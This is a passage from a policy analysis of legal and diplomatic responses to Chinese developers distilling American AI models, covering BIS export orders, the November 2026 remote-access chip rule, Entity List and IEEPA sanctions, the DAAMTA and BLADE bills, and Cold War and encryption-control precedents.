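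In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review or needed one (S&P Global, 2026). Three other departments receive an ordinary application to sell one shipment of chips, but nobody outside Commerce had to approve this order, which removed two commercial models from the market. Kessler said the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks. He added that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

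### Whether a reply is an export

Anthropic obeyed the letter, so the government never had to defend its reading of the law against the company. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. The legal question remains open, so it is unclear whether BIS could use the same power against distillation.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the government's case depends on what counts as a "release". Showing technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export only if it releases technology or source code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code.

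BIS's past advice is the main obstacle to using export controls to restrict access by customers abroad. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they cannot download it and receive no controlled technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June.

*Harvard Law Review* argues that the risk of distillation does not make access to a model equivalent to a release, though the government could claim otherwise. It compares models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which they mostly can't. The regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, work back from it to something like the source.

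The comparison supports the case of a foreign student in Boston more than that of Moonshot, because sending object code to Beijing is an export. But a distiller in Beijing does not receive object code, and it ends up with a different set of weights. Distillation is therefore further from a release of the model than the reverse engineering that the regulations already allow for.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, describes getting around the word "release" by treating the model's answer itself as the controlled technology. If Mythos writes a working exploit for a foreign customer, the customer has received what may be information needed to develop a controlled hacking tool. This reasoning makes sense for dangerous answers, but not for the solved programming and mathematics problems that distillers mostly collect. A bug fix does not become sensitive because the customer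 later trains a model on it, unless the new model is itself a controlled item. BIS deleted its only code for model weights in November, and even that code had exempted weights that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown thinks the bill implies that BIS lacks this power now. Rozenshtein also thinks it is far from clear that BIS has the power, though he considers the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face. Even if the bill became law, BIS would probably have to classify the models before it could control remote access to them. The old category of weights trained with 10²⁶ operations would be a poor choice, because many of the answers that distillers want come from models trained with fewer operations.

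### European and Chinese law

The European Union also controls electronic transfers of technology. Its 2021 dual-use regulation defines export to include sending software or technology electronically to somebody outside the Union, or making it available to them in electronic form. A French company that lets a customer in Shanghai download listed software has therefore exported it. A licence is normally needed only for items on the EU's control list, which has not included ordinary language models, although "making available" sounds broad enough to cover a chatbot. National authorities, rather than EU institutions, decide on licences, and they can also require one for unlisted items that may contribute to certain weapons or military uses. The EU has no general counterpart to the US deemed-export rule, so a laboratory in Paris can usually show its work to a visiting Chinese researcher without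 a licence.

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Chinese law defines a technology export mainly by the type of transaction, so assigning a patent, licensing know-how or providing technical services to a foreigner can all count. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue, along with some speech and text technology. This gave Beijing a say over whether a buyer could have TikTok's algorithm. China's separate Export Control Law covers controlled items that Chinese citizens and organisations provide to foreigners, which resembles the American deemed-export rule.

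The term "technical services" might cover a paid API more easily than "release" does. But a company that answers a customer's questions does not usually hand over the technology behind the answers, and it would be odd for Beijing to claim otherwise while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish whole models for foreigners to download. Neither European nor Chinese law contains a ready-made rule against distillation that Washington could adopt.

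### What a licence rule would do to a distiller

If Congress settled the matter by declaring every reply to a foreign customer an export, Anthropic would have to get the licence, and it already refuses to serve Chinese companies. A reseller that gives Anthropic false names would also give them in a licensing check. In June, a company with every reason to keep its best products on sale could not tell honest foreigners from Americans at short notice, and it would have more trouble identifying people who are trying to deceive it.

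The rule could also discourage providers from disclosing what they find. BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export even if the company did not know it was breaking the rules. Anthropic counted 151 million messages exchanged with Alibaba's operation between May and July. Under such a rule, publishing that figure would amount to admitting a vast number of violations. BIS could protect providers that screen customers carefully and report what they discover, but the screening standard would then largely determine what providers had to do, and Congress could set such a standard without treating model outputs as exports.

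The June order stopped all distillation of Fable through Anthropic's service for more than two weeks, because nobody could use the model. But it left Claude Opus, the target of Moonshot's campaign, on sale. To end the copying, BIS would have had to cover every American model worth distilling.

Lutnick's approved list of 26 June would be a much better barrier to distillation. If a provider knows each of a hundred customers, a distiller has to infiltrate one of them. Such a list may be reasonable for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic had offered only to selected users from the start, but it is impractical for a product sold to hundreds of millions of people.

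BIS could also act more narrowly by writing to every American provider that serving the six companies in the September advisory, or their affiliates, requires a licence. Cloud platforms and resellers in the United States would then have a legal reason to find out who their customers are. Their current reasons are mostly contractual. This is the most promising use of the tool against copying, but it depends on whether a model's reply counts as an export, which is unsettled. It would also do little about a reseller in Beijing.

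Broad orders have costs for allies and for the companies they are meant to protect. The think tank CEPA argues that the June shut-off hurt people who defend computer networks and angered Europeans. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, add that at leading American developers up to 70 per cent of technical staff are foreign-born, so a ban on foreign nationals can lock engineers out of their own models. (Those who have become citizens or permanent residents would be exempt.)

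Their evidence about customers is mixed. They write that it was no coincidence that Zhipu released GLM-5.2, under a licence that lets anyone use it, the day after the letter. But Zhipu must have built the model long before, so the letter changed at most the timing and advertising of the release. They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic on the access service OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, and low prices are an obvious explanation. Still, a foreign bank that lost Fable overnight now knows that Washington can cut off its access again, a risk it would not face with a model on its own computers.

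### Chips for rent

Training on copied answers requires computing power, and the chips that provide it are clearly exports, whereas the answers may not be. Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said since 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over the internet, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

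The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows the gap in controls on rented computing power by requiring licences for the chips, without declaring the rental itself an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that got its chips legally and later takes on such customers needs a licence for the change of use. BIS could not copy this design for Claude, because Anthropic ships nothing that BIS could attach a condition to.

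The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. BIS warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

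12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

or about 760 H100s. A developer can do a great deal of fine-tuning with that many. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token. To train it once on 39 billion tokens, the lower estimate of what MiniMax collected from Claude by February, takes

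6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (39 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.7 × 10²¹ operations

At a realistic 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 760 H100s would finish the fine-tuning in about eight hours. Pre-training the same model on DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens would take them about four months. If a model used ten times as many parameters per token, the fine-tuning would take a little over three days and the pre-training more than three years.

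A developer can therefore fine-tune a model on copied answers without crossing the threshold. The rule does more to restrict pre-training, large-scale RL and running the model for customers, where a teacher model helps least. It may give developers more reason to distil, since distillation saves computing power. But it also limits how much a company can build on what it has copied, which may matter more than stopping the copying.

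BIS will decide licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Data centres that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In early December, a company like Moonshot could therefore still be using much of the computing power it rented abroad before the rule.

The rule's text leaves some ways around it. BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that work as a unified whole, but a developer might rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites. Pre-training across scattered sites is difficult, but the attempts that a student model makes during RL are much easier to spread out because each can run separately. BIS also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks, so inspectors may have to tell whether rented chips are being used to recommend videos or to train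 a language model. The licence requirement applies only to sending chips abroad or moving them between users there, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

Gupta and Reddie object to measuring danger by computing power. They point out that Ukraine's army uses small models on modest hardware, and that Chinese researchers compiled a dataset for detecting the radar and missile components of American and allied destroyers. No limit on large data centres would prevent either. Their objection is fair if the aim is to keep AI out of weapons in general, but it is weaker against a rule meant to slow the development of the largest Chinese language models, whose developers complain of a chip shortage.

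BIS imposed the rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), and it relied on the same 2018 Act that Lutnick had used in June. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*). But whereas Anthropic received a confidential letter and a few hours' notice in June, the rule has a published text, a numerical threshold that applies to every exporter, and a comment period that runs until 19 January 2027.

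## Blacklists, sanctions and negotiation with China

The November chip rule applies to every exporter. The US government can also punish an individual company, such as Moonshot, for what it has done. Its main tools are the Entity List, the PAIP Act and sanctions under IEEPA. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have used any of them against a Chinese developer for distillation.

### The Entity List

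The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot be sent controlled American items without a licence. The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and in some cases the Treasury, adds organisations by majority vote. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has acted against American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Just Security calls this a relatively low threshold and argues that the record on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax appears to meet it.

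That is probably right, because the committee can list a company without finding a stolen trade secret or a computer crime, and without hearing the company first. Anthropic's claim to have traced false accounts to particular researchers would be specific enough if the committee believed it. But because the threshold is so low, a listing would do little to persuade anyone who doubts the accusation.

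Once a company is on the list, its suppliers must apply for licences, often with a presumption of denial. DeepSeek or Moonshot would mainly lose the chance of a licence for Nvidia's H200. The list does not stop a company from renting chips abroad through an intermediary or carrying its training data to a foreign data centre, though the November rule now covers part of that.

If BIS listed Moonshot, Americans could still download Kimi K3, because a listing restricts what they send to a company. American cloud companies and model platforms would need to check whether their customers belonged to a listed company, but Just Security expects little immediate disruption. The trade listing Axios described would have to go further, because it would restrict Americans' own use of Chinese models.

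Listed companies can also trade through new subsidiaries. Kharon, a risk-intelligence company, found that some had set these up within weeks. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China. The rule was due to come back into force in November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension.

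### Five sanctions out of twelve

Congress wrote the Protecting American Intellectual Property (PAIP) Act of 2022 specifically to address stolen know-how. The President must report to Congress any foreign person or company that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy. The President must then impose at least five of twelve sanctions on each company in the report.

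The twelve penalties range from denying the company support from the US Export-Import Bank to freezing all its American property. Those in between include putting it on the Entity List, barring American banks from lending it large sums, stopping Americans from investing in it and keeping its officers out of the country.

The President can waive these sanctions in the national interest, or avoid triggering them by leaving a company out of the report, for example to prevent a quarrel with Beijing.

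The State Department first used the PAIP Act in February 2026, against a Russian broker that had bought hacking tools stolen from an American defence contractor by one of its executives. The executive had pleaded guilty, and prosecutors could identify the tools he had sold. In a distillation case, officials would first have to decide whether a model's answers contain a trade secret. Just Security advises against starting with the Act for that reason, and because the government can impose most of the same sanctions on firmer legal ground.

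### What blocking Moonshot would do to American companies

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the firmer legal basis. Under it, the President can declare a national emergency over a threat from abroad and then block a foreign company's property. Americans must freeze any of that property they hold and may no longer pay the company, supply it or buy from it. The Treasury, which runs most of these programmes, also blocks any business that is at least half owned by blocked companies. The evidence for blocking a company often includes classified intelligence and can stay secret.

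An existing executive order on cyberattacks might already cover distillation. Just Security prefers a new one because it would let the President start with milder measures than full blocking sanctions. For example, the President could bar American cloud companies from renting training capacity to the accused developers, while the Treasury blocked individual engineers and the resellers that supplied the false accounts. The government would fully block the developers only if the copying continued, and foreign data centres that still served them would then risk sanctions too.

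Full blocking would hurt many American companies that have copied nothing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, examined the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. It found that these models are already widely used across the American economy and that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.

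If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, an American company that pays for Moonshot's API would have to stop. So would a large company whose licence for a Moonshot model required a separate commercial agreement. The committee reports that some new Chinese licences require such an agreement for their biggest users.

The hard case is a company that downloaded the weights for free and has no dealings with Moonshot. IEEPA does not let the President restrict trade in "information or informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied on that exception when they halted the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Published weights might also qualify, but they are more like software than like a film or a news report, and a court could rule either way.

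The Treasury could remove most of the doubt by issuing a general licence, a published permission that covers everyone in a given position. Just Security recommends such licences, along with time to wind down existing contracts. Without a general licence, companies would struggle to tell whether the rules applied to them, because developers adapt and rename open models and build them into other products. Under IEEPA, companies can face civil penalties even for unintentional violations.

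The same strictness could hurt the companies the sanctions are supposed to protect. If the Treasury blocked Alibaba and Alibaba kept using Claude through false accounts, Anthropic would be serving a blocked company. It would then have a reason not to disclose what it found, as it would under an export-licence rule.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Two Republican members of the U.S. House, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (DAAMTA), a bill specifically about distillation, on 15 April 2026. It would require the government to investigate, name the companies responsible and vote on whether to list them, but it would add no new type of punishment.

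Section 2 states the views of Congress, including that authorised training on a model's outputs is legitimate, but the definitions in section 3 matter much more. They define a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use false credentials or break terms that forbid such training. Any one of these is enough, so a developer that opens an account in its own name and trains on the answers against the terms has carried out an attack. A developer that buys stored transcripts from a reseller may not have carried one out, because it sends no queries.

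Officials may infer the purpose of the querying from how many queries were sent, how much they focused on particular abilities, whether the accounts were coordinated, and how the timing related to another model's development. Anthropic relied on much the same signs when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

The bill applies to any "entity of concern", a term that covers everyone located in China or Russia, every company controlled from there, and any other foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. A French start-up that trained on GPT's answers in breach of OpenAI's terms would therefore be covered, but an American company such as xAI could do the same without falling under the bill.

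A separate category covers foreign businesses that knowingly resell access to models to people in these countries who are barred from using them by the provider's location rules. It applies even if the customers do not distil anything, so it would include a reseller that supplied Claude only to students in Beijing.

Section 4 orders the investigation, and section 5 deals with the consequences.

| Time after the bill becomes law | What has to happen |
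|---|---|
| 180 days | The State Department, working with the other export-policy agencies, finishes an assessment of who has carried out attacks, who supplied the accounts, which governments helped and what harm followed |
| 210 days | The Commerce Department reports to Congress and publishes advice on defences |
| 210 days | The End-User Review Committee votes on additions to the Entity List, including affiliates that are at least half owned by an offender |
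| Each year for three years | The Commerce Department updates its report |

The State Department would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those that had carried out or directed attacks in the past year, and keep it online for up to five years. The President "may" use IEEPA to block the property of anyone the assessments identify, but is not required to. The bill does not waive IEEPA's usual requirement of a declared emergency.

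In the bill as introduced, the Entity List vote covers only those identified as attackers in the routine reviews that follow the first assessment. Under a literal reading, the committee would not have to vote on a company that copied Claude in 2026 and then stopped. This limit could be a drafting slip or a deliberate last warning, which would make some sense as deterrence. The assessment is due on day 180 and the vote on day 210, so the committee would have about 30 days of new evidence to vote on.

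The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) calls DAAMTA a good vehicle but objects that the bill's definition relies heavily on terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between providers, change often and forbid much that has little to do with security. The paper suggests covering only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. This seems a clear improvement, because the narrower definition would still cover the worst conduct Anthropic describes but leave out the French start-up with an honest account.

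Its second objection is that the evidence standard for the public list is too weak, since the government would probably rely on what AI companies tell it. The bill sets no standard of proof for the list and gives a named company no procedure for seeing or answering the evidence. The State Department also could not publish a model owner's confidential information without the owner's permission, so the public might learn little beyond the names.

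The assessment would also produce findings on each developer's methods and on how much distillation contributed to its models. Just Security considers the findings on distillation particularly important. Both sets of findings would be valuable, but only if the government tests the companies' claims and publishes enough for outsiders to test them too.

#### Where the bills stood in December

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended DAAMTA and approved it on 22 April by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The full House had not passed it by mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

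A Senate bill has almost the same stated purpose. Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act on 5 August with two colleagues, according to Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026). One of those colleagues, Tim Scott, chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which received the bill.

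Supporters hoped to attach DAAMTA to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212, as ExchangeMonitor reported in *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). House and Senate negotiators released a joint text on 8 December.

Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes three export-control bills included in the US defence bill. They cover sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China, chip smuggling and chipmaking equipment. The report mentions neither DAAMTA nor the BLADE Act. On 9 December, the defence bill still needed final votes in both chambers.

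### A hundred listings on hold

Washington has done little, though it has the legal powers to do more. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The administration had still not listed them in June 2026 because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report summarised in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In November 2026 BIS added names to the list for diverting chips, not for copying models.

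The administration has good reason to be wary. Beijing can restrict exports of critical minerals, even though it cannot do much direct harm to American AI companies, which do little business in China. Just Security cites research showing that the United States has no significant capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets, and little buffer against a long cut-off.

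In October 2025, less than two weeks after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths. Under the truce that followed, each side suspended its measure for a year. Listing DeepSeek would punish one company for harm that nobody has measured, and it could provoke further controls that leave American carmakers and arms manufacturers short of minerals. The administration's hesitation is understandable even if the copying is serious.

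### Warnings and replies

Diplomacy has been easier than blacklisting or sanctions. On 24 April 2026, the day after Kratsios's memorandum, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security. American and Chinese officials held talks in Chengdu in July, and Trump and Xi Jinping met in September and again in November. On the day of the September meeting, Kim joined the Democratic senators Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren at a news conference to press Trump over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

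China's commerce ministry responded to the American agencies' advisory on 9 September, the day after it appeared. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson accused Washington of trying to monopolise computing power and suppress competition, and said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of distillation. State media had carried similar warnings since at least July, when China Daily published *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

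The ministry is right about the technique, and Washington's documents support it. Its charge of a double standard is only partly convincing. In July it said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but a developer that trains on an open-weight model under a permissive licence has permission to do so. The ministry could make a stronger case by citing DAAMTA, which would expose foreign companies to sanctions for conduct that American companies could engage in freely. As Chen and Li report it, the ministry's reply does not address the false accounts.

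Beijing could also respond by restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which the House Homeland Security Committee says it has reportedly considered. This would hurt the American companies that build on them. Nearly 200 American start-ups have urged the US government not to cut off that access, according to Chen and Li. A Chinese restriction would also give those in Washington who fear dangerous open-weight models part of what they want.

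### Whether sanctions would stop the copying

A sanction deters a company only if the company still has something to lose from it, and American rules have already taken a good deal from Chinese AI developers.

| What a Chinese developer might want | Without any listing | On the Entity List | Fully blocked under IEEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 chips | Possible, case by case | Very unlikely if BIS presumes refusal | Barred |
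| Claude | Anthropic already refuses | No change | No change for the developer |
| Large-scale computing rented abroad | Chips for it need a licence since November | No direct change | Foreign landlords may risk sanctions too |
| American customers and dollar payments | Allowed | Allowed, though some companies may back away | Barred |

The Entity List does little to deter a developer that has no prospect of an H200 licence and few American customers. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic says Zhipu was distilling Claude on a large scale about 17 months later. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, a restricted American model from five months earlier.

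Zhipu's case suggests that a listing does not stop a company from copying or making progress. It is weaker evidence about whether the threat of a listing would work. BIS did not list Zhipu for distillation, so Zhipu had no reason to think that stopping would get it removed from the list. The listing may also have slowed Zhipu by making chips harder to get.

The threat of full blocking would worry some companies more than others. Alibaba has shares on the New York Stock Exchange and customers around the world, and MiniMax was earning most of its revenue outside China when it went public in January 2026. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, probably has much less to lose. Alibaba has the most to lose, but it would also be the hardest for Washington to block, because doing so would hurt American shareholders and the many businesses that trade through its websites.

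Chinese developers can see this, and they know about the hundred listings on hold. The earlier penalty estimate of about $53 million was based on the assumption that punishment always follows detection. If a developer expects Washington to act in only one in ten detected cases, the penalty has to be about $530 million to have the same effect.

Just Security argues that discretion gives the President leverage, because a threat that the President can withdraw gives the other side a reason to change its behaviour. The argument is sound in principle, but the Entity List is poorly suited to this kind of bargaining. The End-User Review Committee can add a company by majority vote but remove one only by unanimous vote, so a developer that stops copying cannot count on being removed.

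H200 export licences would make a better bargaining tool. BIS could refuse them to companies that distil without permission and approve them for companies that have stopped, without listing anybody. However, the chips would help Chinese developers that accepted the offer to close the gap by other means. The offer would also work only while Washington could still approve chip sales. A statutory ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, like the one in the December defence bill, may be worth having for other reasons, but it applies whether or not the buyer has ever copied anything, so a developer cannot earn an exemption by stopping.

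A promise to stop distilling would be hard to verify, since a developer can buy transcripts that leave no trace in a provider's logs. Resellers are easier to watch because they advertise openly, and American officials could see whether Beijing had shut them down. Beijing could close them without giving up its position that distillation is a neutral technique, because many resellers are accused of using stolen cards and false identities. Closing them would make American models harder for Chinese developers and ordinary users to reach, and Beijing would presumably want something in return, such as a longer suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

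## What earlier controls on technology transfer achieved

The United States has tried to keep technology from its rivals for most of the period since the Second World War. Three of those efforts are relevant to distillation: the Cold War embargo on advanced equipment, the controls on encryption software and the secrecy of nuclear weapon designs. A 1984 law against copying the layout of computer chips is also relevant, because Congress passed it to deal with commercial rivals rather than enemies.

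### CoCom and the quieter submarines

From 1950 the Western allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It kept secret lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. A member that wanted to sell the Soviet bloc one of the more sensitive items needed every other member's consent. But no treaty bound the members, and CoCom could not punish one that broke the rules, as Wrubel (1989) explains in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*. Each government decided for itself which sales to bring to the committee. In 1976 an American company wanted to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses, and Washington agreed because similar presses were already available from France. CoCom refused because France had never sought approval for its own sales and would not admit to them.

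The best-known leak began in 1980, after John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviet Union, revealed how easily the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. A Soviet trade organisation went looking for machines that could cut smoother propellers. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, supplied four for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each machine weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, provided the computers that ran them.

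Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools with nine independent axes of movement, although CoCom's rules barred the export of any with three or more. The company told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines had two axes and were going to an electric utility in Leningrad, and no inspector questioned it. It later sold the same customer four five-axis machines, passed off as drilling machines. By one account, the sales came to light because an employee of the trading firm that arranged them wrote to CoCom, but Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from other clues. Since false paperwork could hide even large machines, it is unsurprising that someone distilling a model can hide among an AI company's customers by using false names.

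Wrubel reports a Pentagon official's estimate that Toshiba's machines saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development and would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion to counter. Other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that none was reliable. A Defense News article from December 1987, reprinted in the Reagan Library's *Special Edition -- Technology Security* (1987), gave reasons to doubt that the machines explained why Soviet submarines had become quieter. Its main source, the whistle-blower Kumagai, calculated that the Soviets were unlikely to have made high-performance propellers on the machines before 1985, but the first of four quieter classes of submarine had appeared in 1978. An American official had earlier insisted that Soviet submarines went silent only after the machines arrived, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba*.

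Like the Toshiba case, the dispute about Kimi K3 and Fable 5 depends on dates, and in both cases the dates count against the larger claim. Toshiba's machines could still have sped up the production of later submarines, which Kumagai thought was the real danger. The information from Walker's spy ring may have mattered as much as the machines. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) suggests that the Soviets had known the relevant ideas for years but began to act on them only when that information forced them to accept how noisy their submarines were. An embargo on machine tools could not have kept the information from them, just as limits on access to o1 could not have hidden that the model existed.

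Toshiba was also one of several suppliers. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. A buyer with that many suppliers can replace one it loses, as Moonshot did when it turned to Google's and Meta's models.

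#### What the embargo gained and cost

The embargo as a whole seems to have worked better than the Toshiba affair suggests. In 1987 the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* concluded that the Soviet Union was five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technology and was not catching up. It is unclear how much of this gap the controls explain, because the Soviet economy was poor at innovation anyway. The report also found that espionage, which export controls do not prevent, accounted for a large share of the Western technology the Soviets obtained.

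A study for the panel estimated that the controls directly cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The Pentagon had estimated that without the controls the United States would need to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence. If both are yearly figures, the estimated benefit was about 0.8 to 1.6 times the estimated cost. The panel doubted the Pentagon's figures, and the Pentagon had declined to supply the data behind them. Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary who had pushed hardest for strict controls, dismissed the panel as mostly people with a financial interest in the outcome.

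The panel thought that copying finished products was generally unproductive for many items, such as advanced semiconductors, because having the product did not give the Soviets the means to make it. They gained far more from a few pieces of "keystone equipment", the machines that make other things. This is the panel's most useful finding for AI, and it implies that AI chips are better targets for export controls than a model's answers. But a model's answers are more useful to a copier than a finished semiconductor was to a Soviet engineer, because a developer with enough computing power can train a model on the answers directly.

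American pressure on allies sometimes backfired. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign companies that used American parts from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France blocked companies on their territory from complying. Wallerstein and Snyder write in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (1991) that the quarrel left the leading allies suspicious of American motives for years. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, which shut out allied citizens along with everyone else, risked the same reaction.

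The response to Toshiba was more successful, largely because Japan and Norway tightened their own controls. Japan raised the maximum prison term from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. A US government paper in the CIA's archive called such improvements the most effective approach and opposed making trade sanctions mandatory.

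### Encryption as a munition

Software is much harder to stop at a border. Until the end of 1996, American regulations classed most encryption software as a munition, and anyone who wanted to export it needed a licence from the State Department. For much of the 1990s companies could easily get permission only for weak products, typically with keys of 40 bits. An eavesdropper who tries every possible key has to test at most

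2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, did this to a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's browser, using about 120 workstations for eight days. Every extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys in Netscape's American version were far beyond anyone's reach.

American export controls on encryption helped intelligence agencies read foreign messages, but the mathematics was already public and programmers everywhere could use it. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. A foreign bank could buy strong encryption from one of those suppliers, so American companies lost the sale with no benefit to American intelligence.

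The controls also restricted what Americans could publish. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to export it, which in practice included publishing it online. He sued. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explains that exporters could almost never get a court to review a licensing decision without claiming a violation of constitutional rights. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein, holding that the regulations amounted to a "prepublication licensing scheme" and violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

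The court soon withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and in October the government asked to postpone the hearing, according to the docket kept by EFF, a digital-rights group on Bernstein's side. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed the rules. Companies could export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after a single technical review, and programmers could publish source code after notifying the government. The lawsuit added pressure, but the commercial argument had probably become harder to resist. Online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies were losing foreign customers who could get it elsewhere.

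How much intelligence the delay produced remains mostly secret. Some of the harm it caused became visible only in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers, including ones Americans used, into using the old export-grade encryption, which developers had never removed.

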